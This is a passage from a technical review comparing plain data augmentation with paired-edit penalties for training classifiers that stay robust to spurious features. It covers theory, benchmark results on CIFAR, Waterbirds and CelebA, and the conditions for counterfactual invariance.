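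The lower bound applies to every method that must choose one of the permitted classifiers. This includes training with a constraint on pairs, so the bound applies to it as well as to augmentation. The example is artificial, but it shows that a pair penalty can use images more efficiently than augmentation and still be far less efficient than the best possible method.

### Edits that alter the label

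Some edits change the correct label. Suppose a fruit's ripeness equals its redness, so the true weight on redness is 1. Redness has a variance of 1, and each edit adds random colour noise with a variance of 0.5 but keeps the old label. Plain augmentation then gives redness a weight of 0.8, even with unlimited images, because the edited images, which make up half the training set, have the wrong labels for their colour.

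The method that Yang and colleagues analyse applies the classification loss only to the originals and uses the edits only in the penalty. In the fruit example, λ = 1 also gives a weight of 0.8, but a smaller λ brings the weight closer to 1. With limited data, some penalty still helps because it reduces the effect of label noise. The λ that minimises their error bound is proportional to 1/√N, so it shrinks as the number of images grows. With this λ, the excess error approaches zero, whereas the error from augmentation approaches a positive value.

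The improvement therefore depends on leaving the edits out of the classification loss and on reducing λ as data accumulate. A fixed λ would leave a permanent bias. The objective P(f) would also leave one, because it adds a penalty to plain augmentation and still trains on the edits' wrong labels. In a simulation with 50 images and 30 features, the edits disturbed four of the ten features that determined the label. With the best λ, 3.2, training with the penalty gave a lower error than augmentation.

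Augmentation can even be worse than using no edits. Shao and colleagues describe classifiers that can use only the background to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. If every bird has its usual background, one image is enough to learn that water means "waterbird". If the training set instead shows every bird on both backgrounds with the same label, without recording which image is the original, the number of images a learner needs can grow with the number of different birds. Knowing which images are originals avoids this problem. The problem matters only if test birds also have their usual backgrounds, because a rule based on water would fail anyway when the backgrounds change.

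### A test on CIFAR-100

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained the same kind of convolutional network on 10,000 labelled images with seven edits each, and averaged five runs. They made the edits with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen transformations such as crops, flips and colour changes. The penalty was the distance between the predictions for an image and its edits.

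With λ = 0, the penalty method doesn't use the edits, and its test accuracy was 62.82%. Augmentation with the edits reached 69.40%. The penalty reached 68.63% at λ = 1, 70.56% at λ = 5, 70.52% at λ = 10 and 68.65% at λ = 20. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the edits themselves. The best penalty scored 1.2 points higher than augmentation, but at λ = 1 and λ = 20 the penalty scored lower.

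The next table shows the results of keeping λ at 10 and changing either the number of edits per image or the number of transformations in each edit.

| Setting | Augmentation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 edit per image | 67.92% | 70.06% |
| 3 edits per image | 69.04% | 70.77% |
| 7 edits per image | 69.25% | 70.74% |
| 15 edits per image | 69.30% | 70.31% |
| 1 transformation per edit | 68.56% | 70.66% |
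| 2 transformations per edit | 69.32% | 70.65% |
| 5 transformations per edit | 69.97% | 70.01% |
| 10 transformations per edit | 69.66% | 68.95% |

The penalty's lead falls from 2.1 points with one edit per image to 1.0 with 15, as the theory predicts. One edit per image with the penalty works better than 15 without it. However, every run used 10,000 labelled images, so the experiment shows that training with the penalty needs fewer edits, but not how many labelled images it saves.

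With ten stacked transformations, the penalty does worse than augmentation. Yang and colleagues think such heavy edits often change the correct label, so the penalty enforces agreement where the predictions should differ. In their theory, λ should be smaller in this case, but it stayed at 10 in the experiment. A smaller value might have put the penalty ahead again.

*The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) derives a similar trade-off for augmentation alone. Small transformations do little to stop a model from memorising its training images, while large ones make the training data less like the test data. This agrees with the augmentation results, which peaked at five transformations. The analysis doesn't cover pair penalties. It also treats any difference between originals and edits as harmful, although background swaps are meant to create that difference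 to prepare the model for a changed test set.

### When the background predicts the label

Neither the linear theorem nor the CIFAR-100 experiment deliberately includes a spurious feature. In the theorem, the label noise has no systematic connection with the image, so a useless feature gets weight only by chance. In the experiment, the edits are generic and the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs. The results are good evidence that a penalty can make better use of a few edits, but not that it protects a classifier when backgrounds change.

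A simple calculation suggests that the difference could matter more with a spurious feature. Suppose a linear model's core features leave part of the label unexplained, and the background predicts that part well enough to get a weight of 1 in ordinary training. Adding one edit per image with a random background reduces the weight to 0.5, because the originals keep the old correlation. Adding seven reduces it to 0.125, and a pair constraint reduces it to zero. Collecting more images with the same number of edits per image doesn't close this gap, whereas the gap in the theorem by Yang and colleagues shrinks as N grows.

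In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) treat a label-preserving edit as an intervention on the process that produces the image. They show for a linear model that augmentation reduces the bias from hidden common causes when the edits act on spurious features. They reduce it further by adding a loss that uses the settings of each edit, such as the angle of a rotation. Like a pair penalty, this loss uses information about the edits that plain augmentation discards. They show the improvement in theory for unlimited data and in simulations with limited data, but they don't compare the loss with a pair penalty.

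## Experiments that use the same edits both ways

In theory, a pair penalty gets more out of a few edits than plain augmentation does. Most published results don't show how much more, because the method with the penalty often also has better edits, more images per training step or a different classification loss. A useful experiment trains two networks on the same edits and changes only whether the loss uses the link between each edit and its original.

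### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both networks should train on the same edited images, prepared in the same way. Goel and colleagues use the whole picture in Waterbirds, while Sagawa and colleagues crop the edges, which removes some of the misleading background. This difference may help explain why Goel and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of only 83.8% for group DRO, when other papers report about 91%.

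Both networks should also process the same number of images per training step. Computing the penalty requires both images in a pair to be in the batch, so 64 originals become 128 images. If the network without the penalty processes only the 64 originals, it trains on half as many images per step.

Tuning is harder to equalise, because the penalty adds a setting, λ. If λ had no effect and repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs with different values of λ would still score about 1.2 points above the typical run. Researchers should therefore choose λ on separate validation data and put as much effort into tuning the augmentation, including the strength of the edits and their weight in the loss. In Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 test on Waterbirds, giving the rare groups more weight helped plain augmentation almost as much as feature matching did.

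Finally, both methods need the same group labels and the same rule for choosing the final model. In Goel and colleagues' test on photographs of skin lesions, changing this rule affected worst-group accuracy about as much as changing the method. When they chose models by worst-group accuracy, ordinary training scored 65.6% on its worst group and CAMEL scored 77.5%. When they chose by the area under the ROC curve, the scores were 52.9% and 66.7%.

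### A hundred rotated digits

In the earliest of these comparisons, and one of the simplest, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017, *Guarding Against Adversarial Domain Shifts with Counterfactual Regularization*) trained two versions of a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST digits and 100 copies rotated by between 35 and 70 degrees. The versions had the same architecture and training images. One treated the copies as ordinary labelled images, while the other added the CoRe penalty to its loss for each rotated copy and its original. The penalty reduced the error rate on rotated test digits from 32.86% to 16.33%, averaged over five runs.

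A later version of the paper used 200 copies, and the penalty again roughly halved the error, from 22% to 10%. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tried other numbers of copies, up to 5,000, and the penalty lowered the error on rotated digits every time. With only 1,000 original digits, the penalty also helped on upright ones.

This is close to a fair test. The images, labels and network are the same, and no group labels are involved. The main difference is how much influence the copies have. In plain augmentation, 100 copies make up about 1% of the loss. With batches of 120 images, roughly three batches in ten contain no rotated copy. A large λ gives those few copies much more influence on the weights, but so would repeating each copy 20 times. The experiment doesn't include a run with repeated copies, so part of the gain may come from the extra emphasis rather than the pairing.

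The copies also keep the same angle throughout training. Most people who augment images with rotations would draw a new angle each time a digit comes up, which takes almost no extra computation and would make the baseline stronger. The result is more relevant to edits that are hard to produce, such as ones that a person has to make or check, because there may be only 100 copies available.

### Copies that leave the spurious link in place

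Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tested edits to colour, a feature that is linked to the label, unlike rotation in that experiment. They trained a network to distinguish horses from elephants using 1,850 images, 250 of which were grey copies of elephant photographs. They tested it on images in their original colours and on a second set with grey horses and reddish-brown elephants.

| Training on the same images | Error, original colours | Error, changed colours |
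|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 24% | 52% |
| With the penalty | 30% | 30% |

Without the penalty, the network does no better than guessing once the colours change. This is expected, because the copies don't weaken the link between grey and "elephant". Suppose that colour has a value of 0.9 in an elephant photograph, 1 in its grey copy and −1 in a horse photograph. Colour separates the two animals perfectly with or without the copy, so plain augmentation doesn't change the weight w on colour. But if the elephant photograph and its copy must get the same score, then 0.1w = 0, so w must be zero. The two images are so similar in colour that the squared difference between their scores is only 0.01w², so a penalty needs a large λ to push w close to zero.

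For the same reason, adding compressed copies without a penalty didn't help in the glasses test. Low image quality was still correlated with glasses in the enlarged training set.

In a third experiment, the network had to tell drawings of children from drawings of adults. The children were shorter, which is the core feature, but they also moved more. The 20,000 drawings included 50 pairs that showed the same person in slightly different movements. On drawings like the training set, the error rate was 3% without the penalty and 4% with it. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen reversed the link between age and movement, the rates rose to 41% and 9%. They point out that more pairs wouldn't help a network trained without the penalty, because those would also mostly show lively children and adults standing still.

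All three tests use the same images for the penalty and for plain augmentation, but the images suit only the penalty. Someone planning to use plain augmentation would have made grey horses instead of grey elephants. The large gaps are therefore a poor guide to results when the edits break the spurious link, as background swaps usually do. They do show a real advantage of the penalty, since a model trained with it can learn from edits to a single class.

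This could matter in medicine. In the skin-lesion photographs, about half of the benign lesions have a coloured bandage next to them and none of the malignant ones do. CAMEL's edits add or remove bandages on benign lesions only, so every image with a bandage in the enlarged training set is still benign. Accuracy on malignant lesions was 65.6% with ordinary training, 65.0% with group DRO and 78.9% with CAMEL. But Goel and colleagues did not report results for these edits used as plain augmentation, so the result is consistent with the explanation but does not test it directly.

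### Random rotations and a worst-case score

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, by Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), came closest to meeting the conditions above. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN house numbers, rotating images by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to three pixels. For the worst-case score, they tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each test image and counted it as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

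The table shows their results for two ways of choosing the edits. The first uses one random transformation, and the second draws ten and keeps the one with the highest loss or penalty. The penalty is the KL divergence between the predictions for the original and edited images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
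| Random edits and penalty | 89.47% | 73.22% | 96.23% | 90.92% |
| Hardest of ten edits | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Hardest of ten edits and penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |

With random edits, the penalty adds 14.9 points to the worst-case score on CIFAR-10 and 8.3 points on SVHN. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml trained every network for the same number of steps with 64 originals per step. To account for the number of images, they also trained the networks without a penalty on batches of 128 and reported whichever result was better. Scores are averages over five runs.

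They chose the λ with the best worst-case score on the test images, which favours the penalty. This can't explain a 15-point gap, particularly since training with the penalty did better than training without it over a wide range of λ.

The choice of score matters more. An image fails the worst-case test if the classifier mislabels any of its 775 versions, so the agreement between versions that the penalty enforces helps on this test. The penalty lowered accuracy by half a point on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but raised it by 2.3 points on unaltered house numbers, probably because real house numbers are often tilted.

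Better augmentation also closes much of the gap. On CIFAR-10, choosing the hardest of ten edits for each image raised the worst-case score to 71.17% without any penalty, two points below random edits with the penalty. Adding the penalty raised the score by another 6.3 points, less than half of what it added to random edits. Random edits with the penalty give a similar result in less computing time, because they don't require searching through ten versions of every image.

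In another run, the classification loss applied only to the original images, and the edits were used only in the penalty. The worst-case score on CIFAR-10 was 73.50%, practically the same as before, so the labels on the edits matter little here.

The paper also has a theorem that helps explain when plain augmentation should be enough. If all versions of an image have the same label probabilities, and the data are unlimited and include every version, the classifier with the lowest ordinary loss treats all versions alike, even without a penalty. The theorem is about transformations such as rotations, but similar reasoning applies to backgrounds. In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label, so the problem is mainly a shortage of birds in unusual places. In two-colour MNIST, a quarter of the labels are wrong and the colour helps to predict which ones. Versions of a digit in different colours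 therefore have different label probabilities, and more data of the same kind would not stop a network from using colour.

### AugMix without its consistency term

Hendrycks and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. They trained without edits that overlapped with this damage, so the test measures whether invariance to one set of changes carries over to others.

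A Wide ResNet trained with only the usual flips and crops had an error rate of 26.9%. The next table shows the results of adding edits, with and without the penalty.

| Edits | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One random chain of operations | 17.0% | 14.7% |
| Mixture of several chains | 13.1% | 11.2% |

The penalty reduced the error by about two points in both cases. Most of the improvement comes from the edits themselves. Mixed edits without a penalty account for 13.8 of the 15.7 points between ordinary training and the full method.

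Even these two points may not come entirely from comparing predictions. With the penalty, the network processes three images for each training example, the original and two edits, while augmentation normally uses one. The penalty method also applies the classification loss only to the original. A cleaner baseline would train on all three images with their labels. *How to augment your ViTs?* has the same difference, since its baseline trains on one edited image at a time and its consistency loss uses an original and two edits.

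### CAMEL's headline result

The results so far involve generic edits or simple changes of colour. CAMEL uses a generator to change a specific spurious feature, so it is closer to the method this comparison is about. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 89.12%, compared with 83.81% for group DRO and 72.71% for ordinary training.

Group DRO was trained without the generated images and with a different classification loss from CAMEL's, so the 5.3-point difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the penalty alone.

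Goel and colleagues also searched different settings when tuning CAMEL and group DRO, though they used the same rule to choose every model. CAMEL's best learning rate on Waterbirds was 0.0001, and the highest they list for group DRO is half that. The chosen weight decay, which limits the size of the weights, was 50 times larger for group DRO than for CAMEL.

### Changing λ and the kind of pair

Goel and colleagues' ablations give a better idea of what the penalty does. They varied λ for four kinds of pairs on Waterbirds and measured worst-group accuracy.

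| What the penalty compares | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images from different groups of a class | 74.22% | 71.88% | 74.22% |
| An image and generic edits | 87.50% | 88.54% | 79.17% |
| An image and CycleGAN edits | 82.03% | 83.33% | 89.06% |
| An image and both kinds of edits | 89.06% | 90.62% | 53.45% |

The generic edits, such as rotations, colour changes and cut-out patches, don't replace the background, and some can damage the features that identify the bird. Forcing the predictions to agree then removes useful information, which may be why accuracy collapses at λ = 200. The CycleGAN edits are meant to change only the background, and with them a stronger penalty raises accuracy by seven points. Pairing a gull over the sea with some other waterbird on land does little better than ordinary training at any λ, so the penalty needs pairs that show the same bird.

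The case for learned edits is weaker than it looks from the last column. At λ = 20, generic edits do better by more than five points, and with the best λ for each, the difference is only half a point (89.06% against 88.54%). Generic edits may do so well, even though they leave the background alone, because the group-robust loss already discourages reliance on the background. Their main effect may be to stop the network from memorising the few birds in unusual places.

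The table has no column for λ = 0, so it doesn't show what the same edits and classification loss achieve without a penalty. Indirect evidence comes from λ = 20, where CAMEL scores 82.03%, slightly below the 83.81% of group DRO, which used no edits. If the two scores are comparable, the edits and the new classification loss add little by themselves, and most of the gain comes from the stronger penalty. On the digits with zigzag lines, Goel and colleagues included λ = 0 in their search and chose λ = 5.

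They also compared the training and validation losses on landbirds over water, a group with just 184 training images. Adding the penalty to group DRO narrowed the gap between the two losses, so the network memorised less. This fits the theory that a penalty helps most when images are scarce.

Replacing CAMEL's penalty with the three-way divergence from *AugMix* lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.5 points, and using a one-sided KL divergence instead lowered it by 0.8. An experiment that tests only one penalty could therefore miss a benefit that another would produce.

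### The same generators as plain augmentation

An appendix to the CAMEL paper comes closest to the missing comparison. Goel and colleagues used images from several generators in two ways, as plain augmentation with the ordinary loss and as part of the full method. The table shows worst-group accuracy for both, alongside group DRO's score on the original images. For CelebA, they removed most of the women without blond hair from the training set to strengthen the link between hair colour and sex.

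| Dataset and generator | Plain augmentation | Full method | Group DRO, no edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CycleGAN | 76.88% | 89.12% | 83.81% |
| Waterbirds, Augmented CycleGAN | 63.12% | 84.87% | 83.81% |
| Waterbirds, DAGAN | 73.12% | not tested | 83.81% |
| CelebA, StarGAN v2 | 65.91% | 80.68% | 82.20% |

Plain augmentation did badly in these experiments. Ordinary training without generated images scored 72.71% on Waterbirds and 62.22% on CelebA. Compared with that baseline, CycleGAN and StarGAN v2 added about four points each, and DAGAN added almost nothing. Augmented CycleGAN lowered worst-group accuracy by almost ten points. The generators had little to learn from, since only 56 training images show a waterbird on land.

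The full method scores 12 to 22 points higher than plain augmentation with the same generator. This gain can't all be credited to the penalty, because the full method also replaces the ordinary loss with a group-robust one. Without using any edits, group DRO scored 11.1 points higher than ordinary training on Waterbirds and 20.0 points higher on CelebA. With StarGAN v2, the full method scored below group DRO, so that result is not evidence that the penalty helps.

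Other experiments suggest that the penalty accounts for only part of the total gain. On Waterbirds, feature matching in Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 test and the logit penalty in the tests for *GRIT* added only about two to four points when training already favoured the rare groups, far less than with the ordinary loss. A penalty and a group-robust loss seem to fix partly the same problem. If CAMEL behaves similarly, a fair comparison using its CycleGAN edits would probably show a gain of a few points from the penalty. Settling this would require running CAMEL on Waterbirds with λ = 0 and everything else unchanged.

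### The comparisons side by side

Recent studies with diffusion models have better edits, but they still don't compare training on the same edits with a pair penalty and as ordinary images. Gaudi and colleagues (2025) and Bender and Morik (2026) don't add a pair penalty, and Surner and colleagues test IPG without a baseline trained on the same pairs as ordinary images.

The table below converts error rates to accuracies so that the main results are on one scale. It also includes the CIFAR-100 test by Shuo Yang and colleagues and the ResNet-50 test by Bai and colleagues. The gains range from about one point to more than 20, in large part because of the differences shown in the last column.

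| Study and test | Source of the edits | Augmentation | Penalty | Not held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, rotated digits | 100 rotated copies | 67.1% | 83.7% | Influence of the copies on the loss |
| Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, changed animal colours | 250 grey copies of elephants | 48% | 70% | Same images, but the edits suit only the penalty |
| Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, CIFAR-10, worst case | Random rotations and shifts | 58.3% | 73.2% | λ chosen on test images |
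| Hendrycks and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C | Mixtures of random operations | 86.9% | 88.8% | Images per step, labels on the edits |
| Shuo Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | RandAugment | 69.4% | 70.6% | Best of several λ, labels on the edits |
| Bai and colleagues, Waterbirds, worst group | Training birds on new backgrounds | 76.7% | 87.2% | Influence of the edits; the gain is 4.4 points when rare groups have more weight |
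| Goel and colleagues, Waterbirds, worst group | CycleGAN | 76.9% | 89.1% | Classification loss, use of group labels in training |

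## When equal predictions on pairs do not bring robustness

A classifier can give equal predictions on every training pair and still fail when conditions change. The edits that create the pairs may leave a spurious feature untouched, change more than they should, or remove information the classifier should use. Plain augmentation uses the same edits and so has the same weaknesses, though some of them harm it less.

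### A spurious feature that the edits leave alone

Suppose the background and a watermark both correlate with the label in a set of bird photographs. A linear classifier adds up the evidence for the correct class in log-odds. The bird contributes 2, the background 4 and the watermark 3, but an unusual background contributes −4 and an unusual watermark −3. The classifier is right when the total is positive. Training on edited images then teaches it to ignore the background.

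| Background | Watermark | Before the edits | After background edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 9 | 5 |
| Usual | Unusual | 3 | −1 |
| Unusual | Usual | 1 | 5 |
| Unusual | Unusual | −5 | −1 |

The lowest total rises from −5 to −1, but the classifier now misclassifies birds with a usual background and an unusual watermark. Before the edits, the background made up for the misleading watermark.

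Alavi proves that totals of this kind decide every prediction when a linear model is trained on edited images with the ordinary loss, so the effect doesn't depend on a pair penalty. Worst-group accuracy never falls as the edits cover more features, although accuracy on a particular group can fall. The edits don't have to cover every feature. If the watermark contributed only 1, background edits would be enough, because the bird's contribution of 2 would outweigh it.

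The same thing happens with real photographs. Alavi pasted birds onto new backgrounds, added watermarks to some, and trained a ResNet-50 with a penalty on the KL divergence between its predictions for the two images in a pair. Training with background edits lowered accuracy on birds with only an unusual watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and training with watermark edits lowered accuracy on birds with only an unusual background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% without edits, 93.4% with background edits, 85.8% with watermark edits and 98.2% with both.

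Plain augmentation probably has weaker versions of both the benefit and the harm, because it keeps the original images. In Alavi's simulations, editing only half of the training images left some weight on the edited features, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested plain augmentation on ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark. After ordinary training, adding a similar watermark to the test photographs raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points. After training with either repainted textures or new backgrounds, it raised accuracy by 36 points, which suggests a stronger reliance on the watermark. But ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs of cartons, so the six-point difference comes from three photographs. The watermark's effect on accuracy over all classes hardly changed.

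They also combined texture, background and watermark edits, and trained a classifier on them with and without a Jensen–Shannon penalty. The penalty made most results worse. With it, the carton increase grew from 18 to 22 points, the background gap grew from 5.1 to 5.4 points, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 75.2%. This test trained only the last layer, so the penalty couldn't change the features.

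### Label-changing edits and unused core features

Edits that change the label have a different weakness. If an editor turns a robin into a gull in front of the same sea, the sea appears with both labels, so a classifier learns to ignore it. The classifier also learns to ignore any core feature that the editor left unchanged, such as leg length. Gradient supervision has the same weakness.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse this in a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1, the core features vary around an average of yμ_r, and the spurious features vary around yμ_s. An ideal edit moves the core features by −2yμ_r, to the average of the other class, and reverses the label. A least-squares fit to the originals and edits then gives the spurious features a weight of zero. If the edits move only some of the core features,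 the core features left unchanged also get a weight of zero.

Incomplete edits can therefore be worse than none. Let both averages have length 1, let every feature have a variance of 1, and let a be the share of the core signal (the squared length of μ_r) that the edits change. On test data where the spurious features carry no information, the mean squared difference from the ideal classifier's scores is 1/6 without edits and

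(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

with incomplete ones. At a = 0.25 this is 0.30, compared with 0.17 for training without edits. The edits do harm whenever a is below 0.5. (Joshi and He give a threshold of 0.767, but their proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited core features.)

Their experiments are on text, and one task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a language model on 1,400 examples, half of them edits that insert words. It scored 79.3% on new edits of that kind, but 67.8% on edits that replace words and 55.0% on edits that change a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 74.9%, 75.2% and 69.3% on the same three kinds of edit.

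The edits also strengthened a spurious link between words such as "not" and contradictions. On two test sets where this link does not hold, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% and from 63.3% to 55.7%.

All of these models were trained using plain augmentation with label-changing edits, so the results are only indirect evidence about edited pairs of images. The most useful finding for image editing is that, with the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a different dataset rose as Joshi and He added more kinds of edit.

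### Testing with edits of another factor

A practitioner can detect a missed feature by holding out pairs that edit a different factor from the training pairs. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) has suitable pairs for UrbanCars. Some change only the background, and others change only the second object, while the car's position, size and outline stay the same. A classifier trained on the background pairs should also give nearly equal predictions for the two images in each object pair.

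Counting changes in the predicted class isn't enough to detect reliance on spurious features. In the table above, a photograph with the usual background and watermark has a total, or log-odds, of 9. Changing the watermark lowers it to 3 and changing the background lowers it to 1, so the predicted class changes only when both are edited. The log-odds show the effect of each edit separately, falling by 6 and 8. Alavi compares such movements with those caused by harmless edits, such as a small crop. In a test with eight spurious features, counting changed answers found none of them in three of five runs, while measuring the log-odds found all eight.

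Worst-group accuracy can also hide the problem, since it is usually the accuracy on images in which every spurious feature is unusual. Li and colleagues therefore report separate accuracy losses on UrbanCars. With ordinary training, accuracy fell by 15.3 points with an unusual background, 11.2 with an unusual object and 69.2 with both.

When a test reveals a missed feature, that feature can be edited too, but different kinds of edits can interfere with each other. Li and colleagues avoid this by training a separate last layer for each kind of edit and another layer that sets how much weight each one gets for a given image. This reduced the loss on images where both features are unusual to 5.9 points.

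### An editor who guesses the context

A true counterfactual keeps everything that produced the original, including causes that the image doesn't show. An editor has to guess those causes. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, use product reviews to illustrate the risk of guessing wrong. A classifier should predict whether a review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers write in a positive tone if they liked the product and a negative tone if they didn't. The rest are sarcastic, and write in a positive tone about products they dislike and a neutral tone about products they like.

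An editor who reads a positive review assumes the reviewer was sincere and liked the product, since that is the likelier explanation, and writes a negative version. If the reviewer was sarcastic, the true counterfactual would have been neutral. Training on such pairs makes the predictions equal for positive and negative reviews but does not constrain the prediction for a neutral review. Mouli and colleagues prove that pairs from an editor who always assumes the likeliest context never impose more invariance than the true counterfactuals do, and sometimes impose less.

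In this example, the gap closes if the editor also works on neutral reviews. Only sarcastic reviewers who liked the product write neutral reviews, so the editor would guess correctly and produce a positive version, which connects all three tones. About one review in 20 is neutral, so the danger is greatest when the training set is small or leaves out rare cases. Plain augmentation has the same gap because its training set lacks the same versions. Mouli and colleagues recommend making edits for every likely context, not just the most likely one.

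*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) points out that text-guided image editors rely on correlations in their training data to determine what belongs together, so even a minor edit can change something else. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of hair colour edits that also change a person's apparent gender.

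### Weak edits and wrong edits

Some edits change the right feature too little. Feder, Wald and colleagues simulated this with plain augmentation in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023). Accuracy fell as the edits got weaker, especially when the spurious link was strong, but only very weak edits did worse than reweighting the original data.

A hard constraint works better than a penalty when edits are weak, because even a small difference within a pair forces the background weight to zero, as with the grey copies of elephants. If an edit moves the background feature by only a fifth of the intended amount, a penalty on the squared difference needs a λ 25 times as large to have the same effect.

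The ranking reverses when an edit changes the core feature. Suppose this feature is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and one edit in ten replaces the bird with one of the other class but keeps the old label. With one edit per image and squared loss, plain augmentation gives the core feature a weight of 0.90. Adding a pair penalty lowers this to 0.75 at λ = 1 and 0.30 at λ = 10, and a hard constraint lowers it to zero. In plain augmentation, the bad edits act only as a few wrong labels, which the correct ones outweigh. The penalty also reduces the classifier's response to the difference between the two birds, which it needs to tell the classes apart.

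In Alavi's test on the watermarked bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the KL penalty and 96.9% without it when 10% of the edits contained the wrong kind of bird. This is the clearest evidence that plain augmentation can be the better choice when nobody has checked the edits. Bad edits do even more harm when the edits also leave a spurious feature unchanged. When only the backgrounds were edited, making 5% of the edits bad cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, because the classifier could still use the watermark.

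### Checking edits and collecting real pairs

The simplest check is to have people inspect a random sample of edits. If none of 50 is bad, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5.8% of all edits are bad, but that may still be too many. According to Alavi's theory, training on the bird photographs could tolerate about 21% of edits being bad when the edits covered both spurious features, but only 3% when they covered the background alone. Ruling out more than 3% with the same confidence would take about 100 edits with none bad.

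The inspection should also cover whether the edit made the intended change. In Alavi's tests, a text-guided editor damaged at most 0.3% of the objects, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits replaced the background with one of the other type. On ordinary Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 80.0% with this editor and 93.5% with exact background swaps.

Feder and colleagues suggest a statistical check that compares edited examples with real ones that have the intended feature. For example, one could train a second classifier to distinguish edited images of gulls in forests from real photographs of gulls in forests. If it succeeds easily, the edited images differ systematically from the real ones. Filtering needs a separate check, because a gain may come from the extra images rather than from how they were chosen. Bender and colleagues therefore compare their teacher with one that accepts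 or rejects edits at random.

Recording one object under two conditions, such as the same dog on grass and on a road, avoids most of the guessing. Such pairs can also cover factors that nobody thought to edit, like a difference in light between the two places. But the dog's pose may change too, and a strong penalty would then suppress features that depend on pose. Pairs of merely similar images are a poor substitute, as the NCM results on Waterbirds showed.

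### What counterfactual invariance requires

Even perfect pairs help only if the classifier should ignore the feature they change. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this requirement an exact form. Let Z be the feature to ignore, and let X(z) be the image that would have resulted if Z had been z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

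f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, except possibly on a set of images with probability zero.

Most datasets contain only one version of each image, so nobody can check this equation on them directly. Veitch and colleagues derive a signature, a pattern that every invariant classifier must show in ordinary data. It depends on the direction of causation. If the label causes the image, as the kind of bird causes its appearance, the predictions must be independent of Z within each class:

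f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

If the image causes the label, as when people rate photographs, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, the predictions must be independent of Z overall:

f(X) ⊥ Z

In Waterbirds, if the two classes were equally common, a perfect classifier would label 95% of the pictures with water backgrounds and 5% of those with land backgrounds as waterbirds. Its predictions would have the first signature but not the second, so a penalty based on the second would push it towards wrong labels.

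For ratings, the situation is reversed. Suppose that some websites show more beach pictures and also give higher ratings, and that an invariant classifier predicts ratings from composition alone. If composition is equally good in beach pictures and others, the predictions have the same distribution for both. Among highly rated pictures, though, those without a beach tend to have better composition, because they got less help from the website. The predictions therefore depend on the beach once the rating is fixed. (If the link between beach and rating comes only from how someone selected the pictures, and the beach is otherwise irrelevant, the first signature applies again.)

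Veitch and colleagues ran all their experiments on text. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions more stable under edits. On one set of reviews, the mismatched penalty made them less stable.

A classifier can have the right signature without being invariant. Suppose it answers "waterbird" for half of the gulls over water and half of those on land, but every answer reverses when the background changes. The distribution of predictions is the same on both backgrounds, yet no gull keeps its prediction. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that for classifiers with two possible answers, no set of independence conditions guarantees any minimum share of unchanged predictions. Edited pairs have an advantage here because they show directly whether a prediction changes and don't require a choice between the signatures.

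### When invariance gives good accuracy

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant classifier with the lowest loss on the training distribution has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier on new data. The causal relationships and the frequency of each label must stay the same, but the non-causal link between Z and the label may change. These conditions are enough if the label causes the image. If the image causes the label, the proof needs further conditions, including that Z provides no additional information about the label once the non-causal link is removed.

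This guarantee compares invariant classifiers only with each other. A classifier that isn't invariant may be better everywhere if part of the image depends on both Z and the label. For example, a duck leaves a wake only when it swims in water, so a wake indicates a waterbird in any region. An edit that moves the duck to a forest removes the wake, and a pair penalty then teaches the classifier to ignore it. Plain augmentation keeps this clue, because every picture with a wake still has the label "waterbird". Texture can be informative in the same way, since a classifier that must ignore stripes can hardly tell a zebra from a horse.

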